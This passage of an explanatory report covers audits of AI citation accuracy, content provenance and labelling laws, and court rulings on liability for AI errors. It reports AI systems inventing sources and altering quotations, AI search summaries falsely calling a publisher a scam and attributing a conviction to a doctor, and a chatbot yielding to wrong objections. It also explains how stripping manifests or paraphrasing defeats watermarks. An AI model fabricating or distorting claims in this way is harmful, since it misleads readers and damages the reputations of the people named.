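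*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined the citations in three open-weight models' answers to biomedical questions. Nearly all the cited papers existed. They fully supported the claim in 37% of citations, partly supported it in 47%, and were the wrong papers in 16%. The failure rate is therefore 16% if partial support is counted as acceptable and 63% if it is counted as failure.

A partly supported claim can still mislead someone on the detail they need. *Deep FinResearch Bench*, which could not verify 10–20% of claims from their citations, describes a report that said the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The linked government page gave the date as 3 November. The link worked, the page was official and the investigation had closed, so only a reader who compared the dates would have noticed. The driver's 30-day deadline is the same sort of error.

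AI tools also sometimes invent the web addresses they cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the rate at 3–13% of the addresses it examined. Invented addresses are easy to detect because the page doesn't open, although a real page that has moved or blocks visitors can look the same.

### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 news questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one, according to DW (2025), one of the broadcasters.

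Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The sourcing figure includes answers with no sources as well as claims that the sources didn't support. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were all below 25%. In one answer, Gemini treated a satirical Radio France segment as news, added words to a quotation from it, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

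The 45% is a share of answers, while the 11% for AI Overviews is a share of claims, so the two can't be compared directly. Counted by answer, 58% of those overviews had at least one unsupported claim. The journalists also looked for more kinds of problem, but counted only those they considered significant. Broadcasters have an interest in showing that AI handles their work badly, though blind rating should at least have prevented favouritism towards any one assistant.

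On the BBC's own questions, the share of the assistants' answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier research, published in February 2025, to 37% in the later study. All four assistants have changed a good deal since then.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six newer chatbots and found no clear link between how often they cited sources and how accurate they were. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but ranked third for accuracy (93.7%), while GPT-5 cited them second most often and ranked fifth (85.0%). Six chatbots are too few to rule out a connection, but the results show that citing sources often does not guarantee accuracy.

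| Audit | AI answers tested | What counted as support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews for trending searches | Any page cited in the overview | 11% of claims unsupported |
| Webb | AI Overviews for factual questions | The linked passages only | 33% of claims unsupported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews for health questions | The pages attached to the statement | About 43% of cited statements unsupported |
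| Onweller and colleagues | Reports from 11 commercial models | The linked page | 23–61% of cited claims unsupported |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Biomedical answers from three open-weight models | The cited paper | 16% wrong paper, 47% partial support |
| Goo and colleagues | Scientific answers from four open-weight models | The cited passage, with five judges | 3–18% of citations unsupported |
| EBU | News answers from four assistants | Journalists' judgment of the whole answer | 31% of answers with significant sourcing problems |

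Older audits reported higher failure rates. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, which found that 50–90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Those models are now obsolete, but the range also differs from 11% partly because it counts whole responses. When individual statements were counted, about 30% were unsupported for GPT-4o with web search. AI citations have probably improved, but by less than a fall from 90% to 11% would suggest.

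All these audits mainly test whether the source supports the claim. But the source may be wrong, or another AI system may have written it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain, from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

### Quoting the passage

A provider could make checking quicker by showing the exact sentence meant to support each claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, show contradictions between sources, and keep the effort of verification low. If the driver saw "within 21 days" quoted from the city's page beside the chatbot's "30 days", the check would take seconds.

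Ordinary software can test whether a quotation appears word for word on the page, which would have caught Gemini's altered quotation. It can't tell whether the next paragraph contains an exception or whether the rule has changed. Google already links many claims to specific passages, but Oumi's results show that those passages often don't support the claims. The links don't prevent errors, but make them easier to find for readers who check.

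### Automatic checks before display

A provider could also run the support test itself before showing the answer. Goo and colleagues built a tool that does this, using a small model to score how well each cited passage supports its claim. If the score is low, the tool looks for a better passage among those the system has already retrieved. If it finds none, it marks the claim as unverified and leaves it for a person to review.

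The difficult part is deciding how low a score should trigger a warning. The researchers start with n citations that people have labelled as unsupported and rank their scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α of unsupported citations, the tool flags everything up to the k-th lowest score, where

**k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up**

With 99 labelled citations and a target of missing at most 10%, k is 90. The score of a new unsupported citation of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions below, between or above the 99 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the 90th score.

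At this setting, the tool flagged 3.3% of cited sentences from one research system and 6.1% from another. In a report with 200 cited sentences, a person would have to review about 7 to 12, which is far less work than reading 200 sources.

But the guarantee holds only if the labelled examples resemble the errors the system makes. Goo and colleagues set the threshold with easy examples, in which the passage was plainly the wrong one for the question. On harder examples, where the passage was on the right subject but didn't support the claim, the same threshold caught only 37%. A reviewer who read only the flagged sentences would miss most of these. Setting the threshold with harder examples restores the 90%, but the tool then flags more sentences, including more that are fine.

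Finding a better source also worked less well in practice than in tests. On a benchmark where a supporting passage always existed, a simple keyword search ranked it first 69% of the time. In real answers, most claims that deserved a flag had no support in any of the retrieved passages.

The tool doesn't test whether a claim is true, so readers still have to judge the source. But it would move much of the comparison from thousands of readers to one provider, which can also pay people to label the examples.

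### Showing the evidence before the answer

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, tried to change the order in which people read an AI answer and its evidence. They first watched five students use an ordinary chatbot with tables of evidence beside it. The students tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for a match. Some stopped after a few entries, or skipped the check because the answer was what they had expected.

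VArify, a system for food science researchers, hides its answer until the user ticks a box to confirm that they have reviewed the evidence. It first shows a short summary of the evidence and a diagram of the links between foods, chemicals and diseases, taken from a database of scientific papers. The user can also open the sentence behind each link, correct a faulty search and run it again.

Six people with food science experience tried it. One doubted a link showing that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source and found that researchers had injected the curcumin as an experimental treatment. The same person noticed that the system had searched for "pulmonary heart disease" instead of heart disease, and corrected the search. But another participant found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box.

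Lee and colleagues did not compare VArify with an ordinary chatbot or measure how long people took, so there is no evidence yet that it makes people more accurate or saves them effort. It probably adds work, which may be reasonable for a researcher who will rely on the result. The participant also noticed the blueberry error because they knew enough to be suspicious. A user who has never heard of a relevant fact cannot tell from the screen that the search results left it out.

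### Declining to answer

A system that finds no source could say so and leave the question unanswered, but the products in these audits seldom did. The assistants in the EBU study declined only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's earlier research. Agnoli and colleagues found that health overviews lacked sources more often on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%). They recommend that Google switch overviews off for questions that are too complex or risky, but they did not test the effect.

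The audit's own results suggest that withholding unsourced answers would do little to improve average accuracy, because those answers were about as good as the rest. Withholding them would also sometimes remove useful advice. On questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9% of overviews directed people to care with appropriate urgency.

The better argument for declining to answer is that an answer without a source leaves the reader to do the whole check, including the search. A chatbot that can't find the city's rule on parking appeals could say so and suggest that the driver check the back of the ticket. The driver would still have to read it, but would not start with a wrong deadline in mind.

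## Records of where content comes from, and tests of how well they work

A driver who finds a parking notice online may wonder whether the city issued it and whether anyone has since changed the deadline. To find out, the driver needs provenance, a record of who made or issued a piece of content, when, with what tools, and what changes people made to it. An institution can attach this record to the content so that it travels with each copy, or keep a register that people can consult. New laws in Europe, California and China deal mostly with attached marks, and mainly help people recognise AI-made content. Registers, the older method, are usually more useful for checking chatbots' text for mistakes.

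### How a signed record works

The main standard for attached records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. It calls each record a manifest, and its technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, sets out how software creates and checks one. Suppose the city publishes its parking notice as a signed PDF with a deadline of 21 days:

1. The city's software writes statements about the file, called assertions, such as when someone created it and with which program.
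2. The software calculates a hash of each assertion and of the file's content. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code.
3. The software lists the hashes in a "claim" and signs the claim with the city's private key. Anyone can test the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. A certificate from an outside authority links the key to the city.
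4. If an employee later edits the notice in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest describing the edit and keeps the old one as an "ingredient".

The reader's software starts with the newest manifest. It checks the signature, then the time-stamp, then whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It then compares the assertions with their hashes, does the same for any ingredients, and finally compares the content with its hash.

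If a forger changes "21 days" to "30 days", the content no longer matches its hash. Putting a new hash in the claim makes the city's signature fail, and signing the file with a different key makes the software show a different signer. The forger's simplest option is to delete the manifest, which leaves an ordinary PDF with no sign that anything is missing.

The signature often belongs to the maker of a camera or program, not the person who used it. A sample manifest in ImgKey's *C2PA manifest structure*, an unofficial guide, identifies the program as Adobe Photoshop 25.5.0 and lists hashes for the edits and the content. Authors can add a separate signature in their own names, using an extension described in the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*.

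### How a watermark differs

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels. Unlike a manifest, it can survive a screenshot. But it carries much less information, and a detector can miss a real watermark or report one that isn't there.

C2PA combines the two methods. ImgKey's *C2PA overview* distinguishes "hard bindings", which are hashes of the exact file, from "soft bindings", which are watermarks or fingerprints that survive moderate changes. If someone strips the manifest from a file, a soft binding could help software find another copy of the manifest online, a remedy C2PA mentions in its security guidance.

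Watermarking text is harder. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words, which make up about 50% of ordinary text. An ordinary 200-word passage has less than a one in a million chance of containing 140 or more of them.

If someone rewrites half the passage and the share of favoured words in that half falls back to 50%, the total drops to about 120. Ordinary text would reach that total about once in 350 passages. A 20-word answer with 14 favoured words is weaker evidence, because ordinary text would have at least that many about once in 17 tries. A deadline can't carry much of a watermark, because the model can't replace "21" with a synonym.

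### Registers

With a register, the reader checks the institution's own record instead of relying on a copy. Courts, governments and publishers kept such records long before chatbots existed. They suit text well because a reader can look up a law or a case by name alone, however many times people have copied the passage that mentions it.

EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, lists the publication date, permanent web address and status ("In force") of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July. The regulation set a deadline of 2 December 2026 for existing AI systems to start marking their output. A chatbot trained only on the original act could get this date wrong, and a genuine copy of that act would seem to confirm the mistake.

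Signed files can have the same weakness. A PDF of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) ends with an attestation from the state's Legislative Counsel that nobody has altered it since its release. The document limits some duties to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. California removed that limit in September 2026, so a reader could have an authentic, unaltered copy that is no longer current. A register can show the change if someone keeps it up to date.

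Most scholarly journals give each paper a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the publisher's page for the paper. If the DOI in a reference leads nowhere, or to a different paper, the reference is probably wrong or invented. Many older works have no DOI, though. Publishers and databases also record retractions, but only after somebody has noticed a problem and the journal has withdrawn the paper.

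### Three errors, and what would catch them

| Error | Signed record | AI watermark | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a court case | Misses it: a lawyer can sign a filing that cites the case | May show that AI wrote the passage, but not that the case is fake | Catches it, if the court database is reasonably complete |
| A chatbot wrongly summarises a real paper | Misses it: the record may correctly name the chatbot | May show that AI wrote the summary | Confirms that the paper exists and whether the journal has retracted it, but misses the error |
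| Someone alters the deadline in an official notice | Catches it, if the city signed the notice and the record is still attached | Misses it, if the person made the change by hand | Catches it, if the reader compares the notice with the city's own copy |

None of these methods catches the wrongly summarised paper, because someone has to read the paper to find the mistake. Provenance can show where content came from and what happened to it afterwards, but not whether it is true. The withdrawn CorMedix opinion is a real example. For about three weeks, a signature or an official court record would have correctly confirmed that a federal court issued it, even though the quotations in it were wrong.

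The driver already knows that a chatbot wrote the answer about the deadline, so an AI mark on it adds nothing. A mark could help later, if the owners of three motoring sites paste the same answer into their pages. A reader who saw AI marks on all three would have reason to suspect that the pages don't independently confirm the answer. But pasting the text would drop any attached record, and rewriting it would remove most of a watermark too.

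### What a missing record means

Deleting the manifest works for a forger because most genuine content has no manifest either. Let s be the share of genuine copies that still have a valid record when they reach a reader, and assume that forgeries never have one. Finding no record then multiplies the odds of a forgery by

**1 / (1 − s)**

Suppose that one copy in 100 is forged:

| Genuine copies with an intact record | Chance that a copy without a record is forged |
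|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 33% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |

A missing record is weak evidence that a file is fake until nearly all genuine copies have one. For that to happen, publishers have to attach records, and the websites and apps that pass the files on have to keep them. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, points out that a person making a deepfake can leave out the record or remove it with a screenshot, and that social platforms often delete or corrupt records during uploads.

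### Tests on social media platforms

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five companies had promised to label such content, but they correctly labelled only 169 of the posts, or 33%.

A later audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% each. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

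Some of the failures began with the AI companies. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet it did not seem to be adding C2PA credentials to images from meta.ai. Results also depended on the device used to upload the image. Someone who sees an unlabelled image on TikTok can't tell whether it is a photograph, an AI image that never had a mark, or a marked AI image that the platform failed to label.

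The Washington Post ran a similar test with a single video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, on eight platforms. According to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, only YouTube added a warning, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it. One video is weak evidence about any one platform, but the result is consistent with Indicator's much larger samples.

These were also fairly easy tests, because the testers used well-known tools and did not try to hide anything. But the tests took place before the main EU and Californian duties took effect, when labelling was mostly voluntary, so platforms may do better now.

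There is less evidence on how well watermarks survive. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, removed the visible watermarks from five images made with Google's Gemini and asked Gemini about them. Gemini recognised all five as AI-made, probably because Google also puts an invisible watermark in such images. Five images are far too few to give a survival rate, and the test provides little evidence on whether the invisible watermark survives cropping, compression or a determined attempt to remove it. TikTok warns that its own detector can miss AI content if the watermark has degraded or someone has stripped the metadata, according to EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union site.

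Asking a chatbot whether something is AI-made is a poor substitute for using a detector. In NewsGuard's tests, ChatGPT disclosed in only 2.5% of tests that it couldn't detect AI content, compared with 10% for Gemini and 13% for Grok.

### Whether a label helps the reader

None of these tests measured what people believed after seeing a label. The confidence and source labels that Warren and colleagues tested made little difference to trust, but an "AI-generated" label might have a different effect.

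A stronger effect may not be better. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers see 1,000 AI-written claims, of which 950 are true, and that an AI label makes 5% of readers reject a claim they would otherwise have believed. On average, each reader would then reject about 48 more true claims and only two or three more false ones. Labels would do more good on deepfakes, because the fact that AI made the video is usually what viewers need to know.

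### Who must mark what

The EU, California and China all require AI companies to mark some of their output. Their rules differ most on text and on what platforms must do.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for hidden marks from older systems | 2 August 2026, with changes from 30 September | 1 September 2025 |
| Hidden marks | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video | Files of AI-made content |
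| Visible labels | Deepfakes, and public-interest text without proper human review | AI companies no longer have to offer them | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |
| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must detect, show and keep records from 1 January 2027 | Must verify, disclose and preserve labels |
| Must readers look for it? | Yes, for hidden marks | Yes, though platforms must soon make records easier to see | Not for visible labels |

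Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must mark output in a form that software can read and provide a way to detect the marks. Under guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in July, they must mark summaries but not source code, single words, spelling corrections or translations. They also don't have to record a file's full history, and the marks should show how the content was made, not who made it. A driver could therefore learn that AI produced a notice without learning whether the city issued it.

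The act requires providers to inform people by the time of their "first exposure" to the content. For hidden marks, the Commission says in its guidelines that this means the moment when a person opens a detection tool to verify the content's origin, so readers who don't check won't see the information.

Deployers must put visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest. They can leave the label off text if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed it and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The review must include fact-checking, so a spell-check or cursory approval doesn't count. If a city used AI to write its page about parking appeals, it would have to either label the page or have it properly checked and take editorial responsibility for it.

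This exception may improve accuracy more than the label does, because it gives the publisher a reason to check the page once for all its readers. But it doesn't cover private chats, because a summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it is not published.

Companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The European Commission announced the final version in June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the code generally requires several layers of marking and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission thinks no single technique currently meets the act's standards. Companies that don't sign the code have to justify their own methods to regulators.

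The current version of California's law (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who makes a generative AI system available to the public in the state to add a hidden record to images, video and audio, but not to text. The record must include the names of the company and the system, the date, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content. Providers must also offer a free tool for reading these records. The September amendment removed the duty to offer users a visible label (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

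The Californian rules for platforms could make a bigger difference. From January, search engines, social networks and similar services with more than two million monthly users must detect standard provenance records, show users that they exist and let them inspect the details. They must not knowingly strip the records if it is technically feasible to keep them. These rules address the failures that Indicator found, at least for files that had a record to begin with. From 2028, new cameras and phones must embed a record by default.

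China relies more on labels that people can see. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require visible labels on files that users download, copy or export, as well as hidden ones in the metadata. According to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, platforms must also verify and preserve the labels.

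Zhipu AI's Chinese chatbot Qingyan adds a disclaimer to text when a user copies it, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). This is a sensible response, since plain text otherwise loses the record of where it came from, though anyone can delete the disclaimer. The part of Caixin's page that mentions Qingyan is itself marked "AI generated, for reference only", and a reader who wants to know whether the claim is true still has to check it.

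### Costs, privacy and power

A small newspaper that wants to sign its articles needs a certificate, compatible software and someone to manage the keys. If readers learn to distrust unsigned pages, a newspaper that can't sign its articles may lose credibility even though its reporting hasn't changed. EU and California laws offer some relief, but mainly to small AI companies. In the EU, these companies can rely on marks added by the company whose model they use, and in California they can send users to another company's verification tool. A local news site that publishes AI-assisted articles in the EU still has to label the articles or pay for a proper review.

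A record of who took a picture and when could put a photographer in a dangerous country at serious risk. Supporters can fairly reply that provenance doesn't require an author's name. Under the EU guidelines, providers should not process information about the creator for marking, and California's verification tools must not reveal personal information without the person's express consent. That consent needs careful thought because the information can't be retracted from copies already in circulation, and the law requires a warning about this. An author's signature under the C2PA extension is also "non-repudiable", meaning the author can't easily deny it later.

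C2PA also keeps a list of the certificate authorities it trusts, and software may treat a signature from outside the list as unknown. ImgKey's *C2PA Trust List* describes the choice of whom to trust as political and raises the question of whether a government could insist on adding its own authority. C2PA has documented procedures for such decisions, but they have yet to be tested on hard cases. Keys can also be stolen even when the authority is on the list. C2PA responds to theft with revocation, which works only after someone discovers the theft.

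Registers also concentrate power. A government that controls the only official copy of a law could quietly change it. Old signed copies would help expose the change, which is a good reason to have both registers and signed copies.

Supporters of the laws are mostly concerned about fraud and deepfakes. Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* argues that consumers need protection from AI scams, and David Evan Harris, who helped write California's act, told Indicator that the platforms' results show voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". To the extent that attached records are worth having at all, the case for requiring them looks strong, because a missing record is informative only when almost everyone attaches them.

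Even if everyone takes part, a badge that says "verified source" could give readers false confidence. They could easily take it to mean that someone has checked the content, much as one of Warren's interviewees misread a high-confidence label. How much the badge should add to a reader's trust depends on what the signer is in a position to know. The city's signature is excellent evidence of a parking deadline, but it would be much weaker evidence that a leaflet is right about a drug's side effects.

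## Court rulings and legal models that make someone answer for errors

A signature can show who issued a statement, but it doesn't make the issuer liable if the statement is wrong. For that, the law has to treat a company, institution or licensed professional as a liability-bearing authority, one that must answer for what it issues or approves. Courts have only recently begun to decide when AI providers must answer for errors. Judges in Munich and a tribunal in Canada rejected the argument that companies should be excused because people could have checked, while an American court counted a provider's warnings in its favor.

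### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a German publisher's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Ja" (yes) and accused the publisher and a subsidiary of luring customers into subscriptions, demanding money from people who had already paid, and often changing names. The AI had mixed them up with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, which didn't mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

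The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search eight days after the first complaint still produced a similar overview. Google later asked for more information, and the overview eventually changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

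On 28 May, a regional court in Munich banned Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). German law distinguishes between someone who violates another's rights directly and someone who only contributes to the violation. An ordinary search engine falls into the second group, so it has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The court put Google in the first group, where liability doesn't depend on fault.

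The court's main reason was that the overview contained statements of its own. Google's AI had answered the question, organised the material under its own headings, advised readers what to do, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court attributed the text to Google because Google alone controls the AI and its algorithms.

German law treats search engines leniently because people could hardly use the internet without them and because a search engine cannot investigate every page it lists. The court thought neither reason applied to Google's overviews, since people can navigate the web with ordinary links and Google can check an overview against the pages it draws on without contacting anyone. Treating Google as a go-between would also have left the publishers with nobody to sue over the invented claims, because the owners of the linked pages had never made them.

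### "Users can check the links"

Google argued that readers could see from the links that the content came from other people, and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that readers can use the links to check and may know they should. It still held that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page.

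The court saw no reason for readers to check the overview, because it made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court also said the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and open every link. This is a good answer to a company that advertises an overview as a way to save time but relies on readers to spend that time checking it.

The court cited no research on how people behave, but Pew's browsing records suggest that very few readers would have opened the law firm's article, even though doing so would have taken a minute or two and exposed the confusion. A reader who wrongly believes that a bookshop is a scam buys the book elsewhere, and the shop loses the sale. Nearly all of the loss (L in the checking condition) therefore falls on the shop, which has no chance to check.

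Requiring readers to check AI output is especially ineffective when an error harms a third party, because even a careful reader protects the publisher only from that reader's own mistake.

The ruling may also require Google to do more than test its citations automatically. Some of the accusations, such as the claim that nobody answered the phone, may have come from real customer reviews. The court still banned them because Google's AI had put them in its own words and Google had not shown that they were true. A system could pass the support test described in earlier audits and still repeat a false review.

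### An interim order under appeal

The order is an interim injunction, which a German court can issue quickly based on documents and sworn statements. It requires Google to stop but awards the publishers no compensation. The publishers lost on two points. They had not shown that a claim about their working with a debt collector was false, and another statement they objected to did not appear in the overviews.

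LG München I left open whether a provider has to check a particular statement before receiving a complaint about it. The publishers had complained twice, so the answer made no difference in their case. It matters for people who have not yet complained, because if the duty starts only with a complaint, they bear the harm from the first error.

Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The company told a news site that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. No appeal decision seems to have appeared by early December. German procedure doesn't allow interim cases to reach the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, so this dispute can't settle the law unless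 the parties also fight a full case.

### Other German decisions

Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* discusses the Munich judgment alongside three others. In May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may hear that case before the Munich one. In September 2025, a Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect a person's or organisation's reputation, to something a chatbot had made up. That same month, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable under competition law for an AI overview.

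Vetrugno sees these rulings as converging. That seems right about the general direction, but the Frankfurt claim failed. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, a group of doctors argued that an overview of a surgical procedure hurt their business through its errors and the lost clicks. No patients were suing, although an inaccurate medical explanation affects them most.

The newest ruling found Google responsible for AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor and former professor. When someone searched for the doctor's name with the German word for a suspension from work, AI Mode described a criminal conviction and several employment disputes that actually involved a different professor. The doctor wrote to Google on the day a colleague pointed this out. Google said it would do nothing, and a lawyer's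 letter didn't change that.

On 24 September 2026, a court in Aachen banned the statements, following the reasoning from Munich. It said Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. This seems optimistic as a general method, because a chatbot may give way to an objection even when it is wrong, and the test would then delete true statements about people who complain. In this case, though, Google had the doctor's written account and two chances to look into it.

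On 1 June, a Berlin court rejected a perfume distributor's claim over Google's AI Overviews, which had mentioned its brands alongside cheaper imitations (LG Berlin II, 2026). The court held that Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising. According to Beckmann (2026), the court reasoned that Google merely creates the technical conditions for showing other people's content and does not steer what the text contains.

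That is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's view that Google alone controls the algorithms. *KI Flash* (2026), a comparison by the law firm SKW Schwarz, finds the two decisions compatible because the Berlin texts stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a result. This explanation has some merit, but trademark law also applies a different test, since a company can be the author of a sentence without using a brand in it to sell anything.

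### A Canadian customer and an American radio host

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024, the person who relied on the error also suffered the loss. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to the bereavement travel page, where the airline said that the reduction did not apply after the trip.

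The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on its website. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers "should have to double-check information found in one part of its website" against another part. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

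As in the Munich case, one click would have revealed the error, but the company was still liable. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. But its reasoning is persuasive, because Air Canada sets its own refund rules and could correct the chatbot once for all its customers. A driver who got the wrong appeal deadline from the city's chatbot would have a similar complaint, but might still be unable to appeal, since a city can't always waive a deadline set by law.

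*Walters v. OpenAI* had the opposite outcome. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it generated a false summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, soon realised that the summary was wrong, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for the company without a trial.

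OpenAI's general warnings were only part of the reason Walters lost. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, given the warnings and the replies in which ChatGPT had said it could not open the document. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages. OpenAI would have had a weaker defense if Riehl had believed the answer and repeated it on air.

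| Case | Who read the error | Who suffered from it | What the law required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, May 2026 | Google users | Two publishers | An unlawful statement, without proof of fault | Interim ban |
| Aachen, September 2026 | Google users | A doctor | The same, and Google knew of the error | Interim ban |
| *Moffatt* | A customer | The same customer | Carelessness, and reasonable reliance | C$812.02 |
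| *Walters* | A sceptical journalist | A radio host, with no proven loss | A statement of fact, fault and recoverable damages | Claim failed |
| Berlin, June 2026 | Google users | A perfume distributor | Use of a trademark in Google's own marketing | Claim failed |

Walters sought damages for a statement that its only known reader had disbelieved. The German claimants sought an order to stop Google from showing false statements on a public search page, and such an order doesn't require fault. Because of these differences, the rulings don't show that Germany and Canada have rejected disclaimers while the United States has accepted them.

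### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer in a contract can limit what a user can claim from the provider, as OpenAI's consumer terms do. It can't bind someone who never agreed to it, such as a publisher that an AI system has wrongly called a scam. Even against a customer, the company has to produce the term as evidence. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but didn't give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

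A warning can also affect how a reasonable reader understands a statement, which is how it helped OpenAI against Walters. A warning works best when it is specific and appears with the answer. A user who is told that the system cannot open a particular document has reason to doubt the summary that follows. A notice on a help page has much less effect. The Munich court found that nothing in the overview itself indicated it might be unreliable, although Google's help page does warn of mistakes.

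If courts gave general disclaimers more weight, providers could protect themselves with vague warnings instead of the specific guidance that Kelley's respondents wanted.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product. The producer is strictly liable, so an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between the two, but not carelessness. Courts can presume some of this when the technology makes it too hard to prove. A company cannot use its terms of service to escape this liability.

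The directive covers only some of the harm that hallucinations can cause. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, exclude purely financial loss. Damage to reputation isn't covered, and companies can't claim. The directive would therefore not have helped Moffatt, the Munich publishers or the driver who misses a deadline.

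Suppose instead that a chatbot tells a patient to take five times the correct dose of a drug and the patient ends up in hospital. Physical injury is on the list, but under the recitals information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, a reader suffered a toxic reaction after an Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was not part of its physical properties.

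A provider could argue that a chatbot's answer is information in the same sense. The patient could reply that the answer is what the software does, so a dangerous answer is a fault in how the product works. The patient's argument seems better to me in principle than the newspaper comparison suggests,

 since no editor chose the words and the software produced them on request. The question remains open until a court decides it.

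People who suffer financial or reputational harm have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made courts presume fault for a broad range of damage, but later withdrew it (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*).

### A model of who should pay

De Chiara and Manna, of the University of Barcelona, and Singh, of Johns Hopkins University, built a formal model of the choice between making users pay for AI errors and making developers pay. The user is someone like an engineer or a doctor, who decides whether to go ahead with something that might harm other people. The model works like this:

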